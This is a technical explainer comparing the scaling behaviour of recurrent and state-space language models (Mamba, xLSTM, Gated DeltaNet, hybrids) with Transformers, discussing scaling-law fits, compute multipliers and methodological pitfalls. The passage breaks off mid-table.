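# Do State-Space and Recurrent Models Such as Mamba Scale Differently from Transformers?

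## What would it mean for an architecture to scale differently?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Most large language models are Transformers. Their central operation, attention, gives each token access to every earlier token, and the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. Recurrent models such as Mamba, xLSTM and Gated DeltaNet instead keep a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens and update it with each new one, so their computation grows only in proportion to the text's length.

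That saving follows from the design, but researchers have to measure how well such models learn. They compare architectures by loss, the average error in predicting the next token of unseen text, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm). They then track how the loss falls as training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOPs), increases. To reach the same loss, a recurrent model might need 20% more compute than a Transformer at every scale, or 20% less. Or the gap might widen as training runs grow, in which case experiments on small models, the only kind most groups can afford, would be a poor guide to large ones.

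### How attention and a recurrent state carry the past

For each token, an attention layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the matches into weights, and returns the weighted sum of the values. The layer doesn't summarise the earlier tokens, so it has to keep all their keys and values in memory (the KV cache), and each new token takes more work than the last. The total work for a text of T tokens is proportional to T².

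A recurrent layer replaces the cache with a state of fixed size, which it updates at each token. Memory and work per token then stay constant however long the text gets. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) describes this as a trade-off in compression. Attention is both effective and inefficient because it doesn't compress the context, while a recurrent model is limited by how well its state summarizes the context. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the size for a single layer at 32K tokens as 512 MiB for full attention, 128 MiB for a common variant in which groups of queries share keys and values, and 1.05 MiB for Gated DeltaNet. Of these, only the Gated DeltaNet figure would be the same at a million tokens.

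Mamba belongs to the state-space models, which take their form from control theory. A layer updates a hidden state $h$ with each input $x$ and reads an output $y$ from it:

$$h_t = P\,h_{t-1} + Q\,x_t, \qquad y_t = R\,h_t$$

In earlier versions, the matrices P, Q and R were the same for every token. This made training fast, because the recurrence was equivalent to a convolution, which hardware can compute in parallel. But the layer treated all tokens alike, so it couldn't keep a name and drop a filler word. Gu and Dao made the update depend on the current token, which they call selection. A selective layer can hold a relevant token indefinitely and let others fade. Its recurrence is no longer equivalent to a convolution, so they compute it with a parallel algorithm designed around the memory of a GPU.

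xLSTM descends from the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network from 1997 with learned gates that control how much of its state to keep, overwrite and output. A classic LSTM has a vector as its state. The version that Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) examine in *xLSTM Scaling Laws* has matrices, which store associations between keys and values. Their size doesn't depend on the length of the text. Its designers also made the update linear in the state, so training can work through a text in parallel chunks, which a classic LSTM can't do.

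Gated DeltaNet also stores associations in a matrix but updates it differently. Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 add each new association to a decayed copy of the state, as *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) explains. Gated DeltaNet first reads what the state already holds for the new association's key, then writes only the difference. In the tests in *Gated Delta Networks* (2024), the decay helped clear irrelevant content and the difference rule helped with memorisation.

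Hybrids mix recurrent layers with some attention layers. Olmo Hybrid, the 7-billion-parameter model that Merrill and colleagues trained, repeats a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer. Other recent hybrids include Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Nemotron-H. A hybrid's attention compute still grows quadratically with sequence length, though in fewer layers, and the model can still look up an exact earlier token in the cache. A good result for a hybrid is therefore weak evidence about what recurrence could do alone.

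### Slope, offset and compute multiplier

A scaling law is a power law that researchers fit to the losses of many training runs. The simplest kind gives loss as a function of compute C:

$$L(C) = E + \lambda C^{-\eta}$$

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited resources because text is not perfectly predictable. If you plot L − E against C with both axes logarithmic, you get a straight line. The exponent η sets the line's slope, which is how fast loss falls with scale. The coefficient λ sets the offset, so changing it shifts the line up or down without tilting it.

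The other form separates the number of parameters N from the number of training tokens D:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here A and α are the offset and slope for parameters, and B and β are the offset and slope for data. The two forms are connected because training takes roughly 6ND FLOPs, and for any budget some split between N and D gives the lowest loss (the compute-optimal split). With that split, both terms shrink at the same rate as compute grows, and the slope in compute is η = αβ/(α+β). *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits the data of the 2022 Chinchilla study, the standard reference for this form, and gets α = 0.347 and β = 0.367, which makes η about 0.178. An architecture could therefore have a better α than another and a worse β, and end up with the same slope in compute.

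Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so researchers often convert them into a compute multiplier: how many times more compute one architecture needs to reach the loss of another. Suppose model 2 trains with a budget C, and model 1 has the same E. Model 1 then needs m(C) times that budget, where

$$m(C) = \left(\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_2}\right)^{1/\eta_1} C^{\,\eta_2/\eta_1 - 1}$$

If the slopes are equal, the second factor equals 1 and the multiplier is constant; otherwise, the multiplier is a power law in compute.

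Two invented cases show the size of these effects. In the first, both models have a slope of η = 0.05, but one has a λ that is 3% lower. Because the curves are so flat, the other model needs (1/0.97)^20, or about 1.84, times as much compute to reach the same loss, at every budget. In the second case, the slopes are 0.050 and 0.052, and the two models have equal loss at 10^18 FLOPs.

| Budget of the better model (FLOPs) | Multiplier, 3% offset | Multiplier, slopes 0.050 and 0.052 | Gap in L − E, second case |
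|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.84 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 10^20 | 1.84 | 1.20 | 0.9% |
| 10^22 | 1.84 | 1.45 | 1.8% |
| 10^24 | 1.84 | 1.74 | 2.7% |

A model with a steeper slope eventually wins, but it may need a very large compute budget to do so. In this example, the steeper model needs about 4 × 10^24 FLOPs before its lead matches the 3% advantage that the offset gives from the start.

### What can pass for a slope difference

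The slopes in the second case differ by 4%, and several ordinary mistakes produce a spurious difference of that size.

One source of error is the irreducible loss, E, which is unknown, so analysts either estimate it in the fit or leave it out. On a logarithmic plot of the total loss, the apparent slope is η(L − E)/L, which is smaller than the true slope η and keeps shrinking as the loss L approaches E. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fits six open Transformers of the Pythia family with and without E, and the exponents differ by nearly a factor of two. Leaving E out for both architectures can still bias the comparison slightly. If two models have identical true slopes and E = 1.9, but one has a loss of 2.90 and the other a loss of 2.87, 3% closer to E, a fit without E makes the better model's slope look about 2% shallower. Part of the difference in offset then appears as a difference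 in slope. Fitting a separate E for each architecture has a different problem, because an error in E also shifts the exponent. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) documents this sensitivity in a comparison of optimizers.

Tuning matters at least as much. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, varying how many hyperparameter settings, such as learning rates, they tried at each size. They could not recover a reliable law with 4 or 16 settings, got an imprecise one with 64, and needed 256 for an accurate one. They also found that smaller models are more sensitive to these settings: the share of random settings that come within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rises from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. A carelessly tuned baseline should therefore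 lose the most performance at small sizes, which makes its scaling line look steeper than it is. If the settings suit small models and nobody adjusts them for larger ones, the line looks too shallow instead.

The FLOP count can also distort a measured slope. The usual estimate, 6ND, omits the part of attention's work that depends on context length. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) put this part, as a fraction of the remaining computation, at about the context length divided by twelve times the model's width. They trained on 1,024 tokens at a time and could mostly ignore it, but they warned that their compute trends might not hold for very long contexts. At 8,192 tokens, the length that Beck and colleagues mostly use, a Transformer of width 1,024 does two-thirds more work than 6ND counts, and one of width 4,096 does one-sixth more. If depth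 grows in proportion to width, and tokens in proportion to parameters, the estimated compute rises about 4,100-fold between those two models, while the real compute rises only about 2,900-fold. A true slope of 0.052 would then be measured as 0.050, an error as large as the entire difference in the second invented case.

For this reason, Beck and colleagues count the operations of each architecture one by one. Lourie and colleagues offer some counter-evidence. They tried six ways of counting parameters, some of which included attention's work, and each gave a reasonable scaling law. But their models were small, and a law can predict larger runs fairly well even when its exponent is a few percent off.

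Splitting compute badly between parameters and tokens can also look like a difference in slope. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most extra compute into parameters, while the Chinchilla law favours scaling parameters and tokens equally. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) calculate that, if the Chinchilla law is correct, a model scaled on Kaplan's advice falls increasingly behind a model with the same architecture and the Chinchilla split at large budgets. The gap reaches a factor of 3.7 at the compute levels of 2023.

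The last problem is that settling a small difference in scaling takes many runs over a wide range of compute. In the second invented case, the losses differ by 0.5% after one order of magnitude of compute and by 1.8% after four. If L − E is around one nat, 1.8% is 0.018 nats, and Kaplan and colleagues put the variation between random seeds at roughly 0.02. Curves may also bend. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* fits one set of runs with a steep regime (exponent about 0.21) and a gradual one (about 0.03), so the exponent a study finds can depend on which compute budgets it uses. The fitting procedure adds some uncertainty too, because a standard optimizer may miss the best fit. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) recommends looking at the predictions of all near-optimal fits instead of a single estimate.

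### The classic LSTM against the Transformer

The comparison between Transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent model, seems to show a difference in slope. Kaplan and colleagues first tested this in 2020 by training both on the same data with the same context length and comparing them by parameter count. The LSTMs did as well as the Transformers on tokens early in the context but fell behind on later ones, as one would expect when a fixed-size state has to hold more and more text.

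Gundlach and colleagues compared how quickly loss falls with compute in LSTMs and Transformers. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their own small-scale experiments and the literature accounted for less than a factor of 100, so they suspected that some improvements grow with scale. They trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats, and fitted a power law to the best runs from 10^16 FLOPs upward. The exponent was 0.093 for a modern Transformer, 0.089 for a Transformer with several components reverted to the style of 2017, and 0.067 for the LSTM. Later refinements of the Transformer therefore mostly changed the offset rather than the exponent.

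Because the slopes differ so much, the compute multiplier depends heavily on the target loss. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss 3.4 nats above the irreducible 1.9, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats above it. In the formula for m(C), exponents of 0.093 and 0.067 make the multiplier grow as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute budget.

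Researchers still disagree about whether architecture can change scaling exponents at all. Gundlach and colleagues cite studies from 2017 and 2022 that found little change in exponents across architectures, and a 2021 study of speech models in which Transformers scaled more steeply than LSTMs. More recently, *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports that enlarging a model during training, for instance by running its layers in more loops, raises the exponent.

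The LSTM result holds up against some common objections. Refitting with other plausible values of E changed the exponents relatively little. The FLOP counts come from a profiler instead of the 6ND rule, and attention adds very little compute on the 128-token sequences in these experiments. The gap is also much larger than in the invented case. Over a tenfold increase in compute, slopes of 0.093 and 0.067 change the ratio between the two values of L − E by about 6%, well above seed noise.

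The experiments span only about one order of magnitude in training compute. By the 6ND rule, the largest Transformer, with 29 million parameters and 40 tokens per parameter, used around 2 × 10^17 FLOPs, and the largest LSTM used around 10^17. In the published fit, the LSTM reaches the lower of the two target losses only near 10^18 FLOPs, so the factor of 29 seems to come from extrapolation rather than from a trained LSTM. At the higher target loss, individual training curves give a factor of 5.9, while the fitted lines give 7.9. The uncertainty grows quickly with further extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023 from replacing the LSTM and from later improvements combined. When they vary the gap between the exponents by 25% either way, holding the loss at 10^16 FLOPs fixed, that total ranges from 485 to 35,860.

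Tuning is harder to judge. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of eleven widths, separately for each architecture, and took most other LSTM settings from a 2017 study. That is a light search for models this small by the standard of Lourie and colleagues. The Transformer's exponent agrees with independent work, which found 0.092 to 0.106, but there is no such check for the LSTM's exponent. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that full sweeps at every size might improve the LSTM's scaling. Full sweeps could also worsen it. If small LSTMs are as sensitive to tuning as small Transformers, better tuning would help the smallest ones most and flatten the LSTM's line further.

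The baseline's design is probably the larger worry. Each LSTM has a single layer, while the Transformers get deeper as they get wider. Gundlach and colleagues found that a two-layer LSTM did worse, which is a fair reason to use one layer at these sizes. But at the largest width, 384, the vocabulary table (50,257 entries) takes up 19.3 million of the LSTM's 20.5 million parameters, leaving about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. The largest Transformer has some 16 million parameters outside its table. The LSTM's training signal also ran back only 32 tokens at a time. Gundlach and colleagues deliberately used a generic LSTM of a kind available in 2012 and excluded later variants such as xLSTM, so their exponent of 0.067 is not an estimate for the recurrent models that compete with Transformers today.

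## What did the curves of 2023 and 2024 show?

Mamba and xLSTM became serious rivals to the Transformer largely because of their scaling plots. Their designers trained several sizes of each architecture, fitted a line to each one's losses and compared the lines. They did not report the fitted exponents, so readers have to estimate the slopes from the numbers behind the plots.

### Mamba on text and on DNA

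Gu and Dao trained models with about 125 million, 350 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters on the Pile, a large open collection of text. They gave larger models more data, from 2.5 billion to 26 billion tokens, roughly following the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. By the 6ND rule, the runs used from about 2 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^20 FLOPs. They trained every size at context lengths of about 2,000 and 8,000 tokens.

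The Mamba paper used two Transformers as baselines. One followed the 2020 design of GPT-3. The other, called Transformer++, added improvements that models such as Llama later adopted: rotary position encodings, a gated feed-forward layer (SwiGLU), a simpler normalisation (RMSNorm) and higher learning rates. Mamba was the first attention-free model to match Transformer++, and it compared especially well at the longer context. It also beat other attention-free models, including RWKV, RetNet and Hyena.

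Gu and Dao give no exponent in the scaling section or the appendix, so when they write that Mamba "scales better" than the other attention-free models, they are describing how the curves look, with four model sizes to a curve. Part of Mamba's lead over Hyena comes from training settings. Hyena was trained with the older GPT-3 recipe in the main plot, and a separate test found that the newer recipe alone improved it a lot. Mamba and Transformer++ were both trained with the newer recipe, so that comparison is cleaner, although nobody searched for the best learning rate for each architecture at each size.

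A better-known claim, that Mamba matches Transformers twice its size, comes from a different comparison. Gu and Dao trained Mamba on 300 billion tokens and compared it with Pythia, an open family of Transformers trained on the same dataset for the same number of tokens. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so a 1% difference in perplexity is a difference of about 0.01 nats in loss. Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters reached 6.22, against 6.73 for the Pythia model of that size and 6.51 for one with 6.9 billion. But the comparison did not include Transformer++, and Mamba's lead over Pythia shrinks with size. Pythia's perplexity is 20% higher than Mamba's at around 400 million parameters and 8% higher at 2.8 billion.

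Mamba's advantage was larger on DNA. Gu and Dao trained models of up to about 40 million parameters to predict the next base in the human genome. At the largest size, Mamba matched Transformer++'s perplexity with between a quarter and a third as many parameters. They did search for learning rates here, and Mamba's best rate was the highest one they tried, so a wider search might have improved its results further. Every model trained on 10 billion tokens whatever its size, so the curves show the effect of adding parameters at a fixed amount of data, not the best use of a growing compute budget.

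Gu and Dao acknowledged that their language models were small, and they left open whether Mamba would still compare well at 7 billion parameters and above. Researchers at NVIDIA took up that question in 2024.

### What the xLSTM numbers imply

In *xLSTM*, Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024) published enough numbers to estimate slopes. They trained xLSTM, Mamba, RWKV-4 and a Llama-style Transformer at four sizes, each on 300 billion tokens of the SlimPajama text collection. They wrote that all the models share "a similar scaling behavior but with different offsets". The table gives the models' perplexities, and its xLSTM figures are for the version that has only matrix memories.

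| Nominal size | RWKV-4 | Llama | Mamba | xLSTM | Llama above xLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 16.66 | 15.89 | 15.08 | 14.63 | 8.6% |
| 350M | 12.62 | 12.19 | 11.64 | 11.31 | 7.8% |
| 760M | 10.55 | 10.60 | 10.24 | 9.86 | 7.5% |
| 1.3B | 9.83 | 9.44 | 9.14 | 8.89 | 6.2% |

A line through the smallest and largest models, using their exact parameter counts, has a slope of about −0.240 for Llama and −0.230 for both xLSTM and Mamba. These are slopes of perplexity against parameters, so they aren't comparable with the exponent α of a scaling law. At face value, the Transformer is worse at every size tested but improves slightly faster as size increases. If the lines continued straight, it would catch up with xLSTM at nearly 800 billion parameters, assuming models that large were still trained on only 300 billion tokens.

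Four sizes are too few to support that conclusion. Without the largest size, the difference between Llama's slope and xLSTM's falls from 0.010 to 0.006. RWKV-4 is also recurrent, and its slope is −0.241, practically the same as Llama's. A second version of xLSTM, which replaces one block in eight with a different kind of memory, has a slope of −0.224. The slopes therefore don't separate Transformers from recurrent models. Individual runs also look noisy. RWKV-4's perplexity is 4.8% above Llama's at the smallest size, 0.5% below it at 760 million parameters and 4.1% above it at the largest size. The gap between Llama and xLSTM shrinks from 0.083 to 0.060 nats, a change about as large as the variation that Kaplan and colleagues found between random seeds.

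Even if the gap really does narrow, the exponents needn't differ. In the scaling law with separate terms for parameters and data, a larger coefficient A raises the loss by an amount that shrinks as the model grows. If Llama and xLSTM had the same α (0.347, from the Chinchilla refit) and differed only in A, the gap between them would shrink by a factor of 2.1 over this range of sizes. It actually shrinks by a factor of 1.4, which equal exponents can easily produce if part of the gap comes from the data term.

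The fixed number of tokens is also a problem because the larger models got fewer tokens per parameter. Pöppel and colleagues gave the smallest models about 1,850 and the largest about 210, all far above the Chinchilla ratio. When they trained models of the 350-million size on 15 billion tokens, Llama's perplexity was 6.1% above xLSTM's, compared with 7.8% at 300 billion. The gap therefore narrows as the models get larger but widens as they get more data. Plotting perplexity against model size alone would suggest a steeper slope for Llama, while plotting it against data alone would suggest the opposite.

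The comparison also matches models by parameter count rather than compute, and parameter count doesn't reflect many of the operations in attention and in xLSTM's matrix memory. Pöppel and colleagues say they didn't fully optimise the architecture or its hyperparameters, especially for large xLSTMs. They used RWKV-4 instead of its successors because they found workable precision settings for the newer versions only after the long runs had begun.

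One of their experiments may explain why Gundlach and colleagues got worse results with two LSTM layers than with one. Pöppel and colleagues started from a plain stack of LSTM layers, added the parts of xLSTM step by step, and trained each version on 15 billion tokens. The plain stack barely learned, with a perplexity of 2,418. Residual connections, which let information bypass a layer, lowered that to 35.5, and a wider projection around the memory lowered it to 26.0. Exponential gates, which make it easier to overwrite what the memory holds, brought it to 17.7, and matrix memory brought it to 13.5. Since the experiment covers a single model size, it doesn't show whether the additions changed the slope of the scaling curve as well as its level.

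Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models*, fitted loss against compute for models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They found exponents of 0.0798 for a Llama-style Transformer and 0.0753 to 0.0768 for three linear-complexity models, which had lower coefficients. They left out the irreducible loss, an omission that tends to make the curve of the model with the lower loss look shallower, and used one learning-rate schedule at every size. The 4 to 6% difference in exponents is therefore weak evidence that the Transformer's slope is steeper.

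### Comparing architectures at equal compute

Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, avoided the fixed-token problem with an IsoFLOP sweep. They set compute budgets from 4 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^21 FLOPs. Within each budget they trained models of different sizes, giving the smaller ones more tokens so that every run used the same amount of compute. They then fitted a parabola to the results at each budget. Its lowest point estimates the best loss an architecture can reach with that budget, and the lowest points across all budgets form the compute-optimal curve.

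They trained more than 500 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and counted the operations of each architecture separately, including the quadratic part of attention. Besides Transformer++ and Mamba, they tested Hyena, which replaces attention with long convolutions, and "striped" hybrids, which combine attention layers with Hyena or Mamba layers.

The Hyena hybrids beat both pure Hyena and Transformer++ at every budget in the comparison. The best share of attention layers was 25%, or 10% if the size of the model's memory is also taken into account. The 25% figure is approximate, because the only hybrids tested had attention in one layer out of two, four or twelve. If attention gave a steeper slope, the best share should have risen with the budget. It stayed the same at every budget, though a test this coarse could have missed a small rise.

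Poli and colleagues also report that their new hybrid designs reach perplexity up to 20% lower than the best baselines at equal compute. Some of these designs include mixture-of-experts layers, which contain several sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token, so the model can have more parameters for the same compute. Transformers can use these layers too, so the 20% doesn't measure what recurrence or convolution contributes.

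The order of the layers also affected perplexity, which ranged from 9.25 to 9.52 across twelve arrangements tested at one size and budget. Simple alternation, which Poli and colleagues say they used for the scaling runs, had the highest perplexity, so a different arrangement might have given the hybrids a slightly larger lead.

Their study does report a difference in exponents, but these exponents describe how to divide compute, not how fast loss falls. The best model size grows as $C^a$ and the best number of tokens as $C^b$. Poli and colleagues found a slightly larger $a$ and a slightly smaller $b$ for Transformers than for striped hybrids, so a hybrid should spend a little more of any extra compute on data. In the scaling law that separates parameters and data, these exponents are

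$$a = \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad b = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

With the Chinchilla refit's α and β, $a$ is 0.514. Swapping the two values lowers $a$ to 0.486 but leaves the slope in compute unchanged, so a difference in $a$ doesn't imply a difference in slope. Poli and colleagues plot the compute-optimal loss but don't give an exponent for it.

They also found that perplexity rises when a model is smaller than the best size for its compute budget and trains for longer instead, and that it rises more in models with a larger share of attention. This could explain both patterns in the xLSTM data. The smallest Llama, with 1,850 tokens per parameter, was furthest from its best split between size and training tokens, so its perplexity should have risen most and the gap to xLSTM should be widest there. Training on more tokens at a fixed size would widen the gap further. This explanation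 is tentative because the measurements come from Hyena hybrids, not xLSTM.

The offset between two architectures also depends on the data. Poli and colleagues repeated part of the sweep using single bytes as tokens instead of words and parts of words, at budgets from 8 × 10^18 to 8 × 10^19 FLOPs. Transformer++ did clearly worse than the other architectures at every budget, and even the models without attention beat it. The ranking on DNA, with one token per base, also differed from the ranking on ordinary text, consistent with Mamba's large advantage in Gu and Dao's experiment. A compute multiplier measured on ordinary text may therefore be wrong for other kinds of data, even if it stays constant with scale.

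On ordinary text, architectures ranked consistently enough for tiny models to predict the order. Poli and colleagues trained two-block models on six artificial tasks, such as recalling the value paired with a given key, copying selected tokens and compressing a sequence into one token. For a series of progressively improved Hyena designs, they compared average accuracy on these tasks with compute-optimal perplexity on the Pile. Higher accuracy went with lower perplexity at every budget, and the same was true of Mamba and its striped version. If scaling lines with different slopes had crossed within this range, the ranking would have changed between budgets. However, the relationship was noisier across unrelated architectures, where a difference in slope seems most likely.

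### Perplexity and the size of the state

Poli and colleagues also looked at how perplexity changes with the size of a model's memory, meaning a recurrent model's state or a Transformer's KV cache. They took the compute-optimal models of each architecture, added up the total state size $M$ over all layers, and found

$$P^* \propto M^{-0.28}$$

where $P^*$ is the compute-optimal perplexity. The exponent was about the same for every architecture, and the class of architecture set the offset. Doubling the state goes with about 18% lower perplexity, while halving the perplexity takes about 12 times as much state. Poli and colleagues conclude that a model with a fixed state can reach any target perplexity, short of the limit that the text itself imposes, by training longer. How much extra compute that takes depends on the class of model.

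Of the results in these early studies, this comes closest to a common slope with different offsets, but much of the pattern follows from how $M$ grows. At a fixed context length, a Transformer's cache and Mamba's state are both proportional to depth times width, with different constants. With this study's settings and a context of about 8,000 tokens, the cache is roughly 250 times as large as the state of a Mamba model with the same depth and width. Two architectures with identical perplexity at every model size would therefore appear as parallel lines, far apart. The shared exponent suggests that perplexity falls at a similar rate with model size in each class, while the offset mostly reflects how much memory each class uses.

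Most of the improvement along Poli and colleagues' curve, which has an exponent of −0.28, must come from the extra parameters and training that accompany a larger state. Gu and Dao made the state 16 times larger in a Mamba model of about 370 million parameters while adding only about 1% more parameters. Perplexity fell by 10%, from 9.73 to 8.71, whereas an exponent of −0.28 would predict a fall of 54%.

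## Do the exponents fitted in 2025 and 2026 differ?

Since 2025, three groups have trained matched sets of recurrent models and Transformers and published their fitted scaling-law parameters. The exponents differ slightly, but most of the differences depend on how the fit treats the irreducible loss E. The offsets differ more clearly, mostly in favour of the recurrent models and hybrids.

### Pure xLSTM against the Transformer

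Beck and colleagues trained 292 Llama-style Transformers and 380 xLSTMs, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget, from 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOPs.

They also fitted loss against compute separately for each ratio of training tokens to parameters.

| Tokens per parameter | Transformer exponent | xLSTM exponent | Shift in loss ratio |
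|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.050 | 0.047 | 2.8% |
| 44 | 0.048 | 0.046 | 1.9% |
| 110 | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.9% |
| 220 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.9% |
| 550 | 0.049 | 0.047 | 1.9% |

The Transformer's exponent is higher in every row. The last column shows how far this shifts the ratio between the two losses in the Transformer's favour over four orders of magnitude of compute. The 2.8% shift in the first row equals 0.07 nats at a loss of 2.5 nats, slightly more than xLSTM's lead over Llama at 1.3 billion parameters in the 2024 comparison.

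These exponents are less certain than one would expect from 672 runs. Most of those runs belong to a separate IsoFLOP sweep. Only 31 Transformer runs and 35 xLSTM runs used fixed ratios, so each exponent comes from about five models. The table gives no confidence intervals. The training recipe for both architectures was derived from that of the 7-billion-parameter xLSTM model and may have suited the Transformer less well.

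The fits also leave out E, which flattens the better model's slope. If E is 1.9 and xLSTM leads a Transformer with a loss of 2.90 by 0.06 nats, the bias is 4%, most of the 6% difference in the first row. With the same lead and an E of 1.2, the bias is only 1.5%. In a more detailed fit from the same study, E for xLSTM is between about 1.07 and 1.20, so the omission probably explains only part of the difference.

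### Where xLSTM's lead comes from

The IsoFLOP sweep suggests that the offset arises because xLSTM's recurrence takes less compute than attention, so the same compute budget allows a larger model. At a given budget, the best xLSTM has more parameters than the best Transformer and trains on a similar number of tokens. When Beck and colleagues plotted loss against model size, the compute-optimal models of both architectures fell close to a single line, so an xLSTM seems to do about as well as a Transformer of the same size.

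The saving depends on the context length. By Kaplan and colleagues' estimate, attention over the context adds 17% to the compute of a Transformer of width 1,024 at 2,048 tokens, 67% at 8,192 and 133% at 16,384. Beck and colleagues repeated their sweep at these three lengths. As the context grew, the best Transformer became much smaller and trained on fewer tokens, while the best xLSTM shrank only a little and trained on slightly more tokens. xLSTM was better at all three lengths, and its advantage grew with length.

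The same mechanism could explain why the Transformer's slope looks steeper. At a fixed context length, attention's share of compute shrinks as models get wider, so a Transformer's actual compute grows more slowly than 6ND. If the two architectures had the same loss at the same size and training data, an exponent of 0.047 would become about 0.049 for the Transformer between widths of 1,024 and 4,096 at a context length of 8,192 tokens, which is close to the values in the table.

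If this is right, the Transformer's steeper slope doesn't mean Transformers will eventually overtake xLSTM. The share of compute that attention adds can shrink towards zero as models get wider, but it can't become negative. If developers also lengthen the context as they widen the model, that share may not shrink at all.

### Gated DeltaNet and Olmo Hybrid

Merrill and colleagues compared a Transformer, a pure Gated DeltaNet and a hybrid with attention in every fourth layer. They trained each at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with the same data and optimizer settings. To save compute, they trained each model once and lowered the learning rate to zero at five points during training, which gave five losses per run and 35 per architecture. They fitted the scaling law with separate terms for parameters and data.

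| Architecture | E | α (95% interval) | β (95% interval) | Slope in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.65 | 0.25 (0.14–0.34) | 0.21 (0.15–0.30) | 0.115 |
| Hybrid | 1.60 | 0.23 (0.15–0.27) | 0.22 (0.18–0.27) | 0.111 |
| Pure Gated DeltaNet | 1.46 | 0.18 (0.14–0.26) | 0.23 (0.19–0.26) | 0.101 |

The last column combines α and β into a slope, αβ/(α+β). The fitted slope is shallower for architectures with a larger share of recurrent layers, but uncertainty in E could produce this pattern. The slopes rank in the same order as the fitted values of E, and a lower E leaves more of the loss for the power law to cover, so a flatter power law fits the same data. The intervals for E are wide (1.11 to 1.87 for the Transformer), and the intervals for E, α and β all overlap across the three architectures.

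Merrill and colleagues therefore fixed both exponents at 0.22 for every architecture and refitted only E, A and B. The data coefficient B came out at 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the Transformer, with intervals that don't overlap. If E and A were equal, the hybrid would need

$$\left(\frac{94.9}{83.7}\right)^{1/0.22} \approx 1.77$$

times fewer tokens to reach the same loss. (The paper describes a k-fold reduction in B as a k-fold saving, which understates the effect.)

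This fit can't show that the exponents are equal, because it assumes they are. When the exponents are allowed to differ, the two values of B are almost identical, at 81.7 and 83.5. The intervals are also probably too narrow, since the bootstrap treats the five losses from each run as independent. The lower B is mainly a feature of the hybrid, because pure Gated DeltaNet has a B of 90.8, with an interval that overlaps the Transformer's.

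The paper also projects that the hybrid's token savings grow with model size, from 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion. This projection uses the free fit, and its interval at 70 billion runs from 0.71 to 5.81. A ratio of 1 would mean no saving, and only the interval at 3 billion excludes it, out of the six sizes projected. With the shared-exponent fit, the same calculation shows savings growing from about 1.3-fold to 1.5-fold.

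The projection holds the target loss at 2.474, so the Transformer needs 777 billion tokens at 1 billion parameters but only 9 billion at 70 billion. By the 6ND rule, the two runs use similar amounts of compute, so the projection doesn't describe the effect of larger training budgets. A projection for larger budgets is less certain. At 10^22 FLOPs, the hybrid is expected to lead by 0.042 nats, but the interval runs from a lead of 0.14 to a deficit of 0.06.

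The two fits also give different long-run predictions. In the free fit, the hybrid has the lower E, so it stays ahead however much compute both models get. In the shared-exponent fit, the hybrid has the higher E, at 1.58 against 1.55, and the Transformer would catch up at a few times 10^24 FLOPs. Neither difference in E is statistically clear.

Merrill and colleagues trained a much larger model, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid, on about 6 trillion tokens and compared it with Olmo 3, a Transformer of nearly the same size. Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's final loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens. It matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens.

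These runs used more than 200 times the compute of the largest runs in the fits. The final losses were 2.14 for Olmo Hybrid and 2.17 for Olmo 3. The free fit predicted both to within about 0.01 nats, whereas the shared-exponent parameters would have predicted a near tie. So the hybrid's lead seems to last to at least 2.6 × 10^23 FLOPs, although there was only one run of each model and a few settings differed. Also, Olmo 3 uses full attention in only a quarter of its layers. The other three-quarters attend only to the last 4,096 tokens, and Olmo Hybrid replaces those layers.

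### Mamba-2 in the same experiments

The fits for Olmo Hybrid don't include exponents for Mamba, but Merrill and colleagues trained Mamba-2 models at the same seven sizes. They measured average loss, in bits per byte, on mathematics, code and question-answering benchmarks.

| Architecture | 60M | 370M | 760M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.155 | 0.839 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Pure Mamba-2 | 1.146 | 0.843 | 0.750 | 0.718 |
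| Mamba-2 hybrid | 1.130 | 0.828 | 0.732 | 0.698 |
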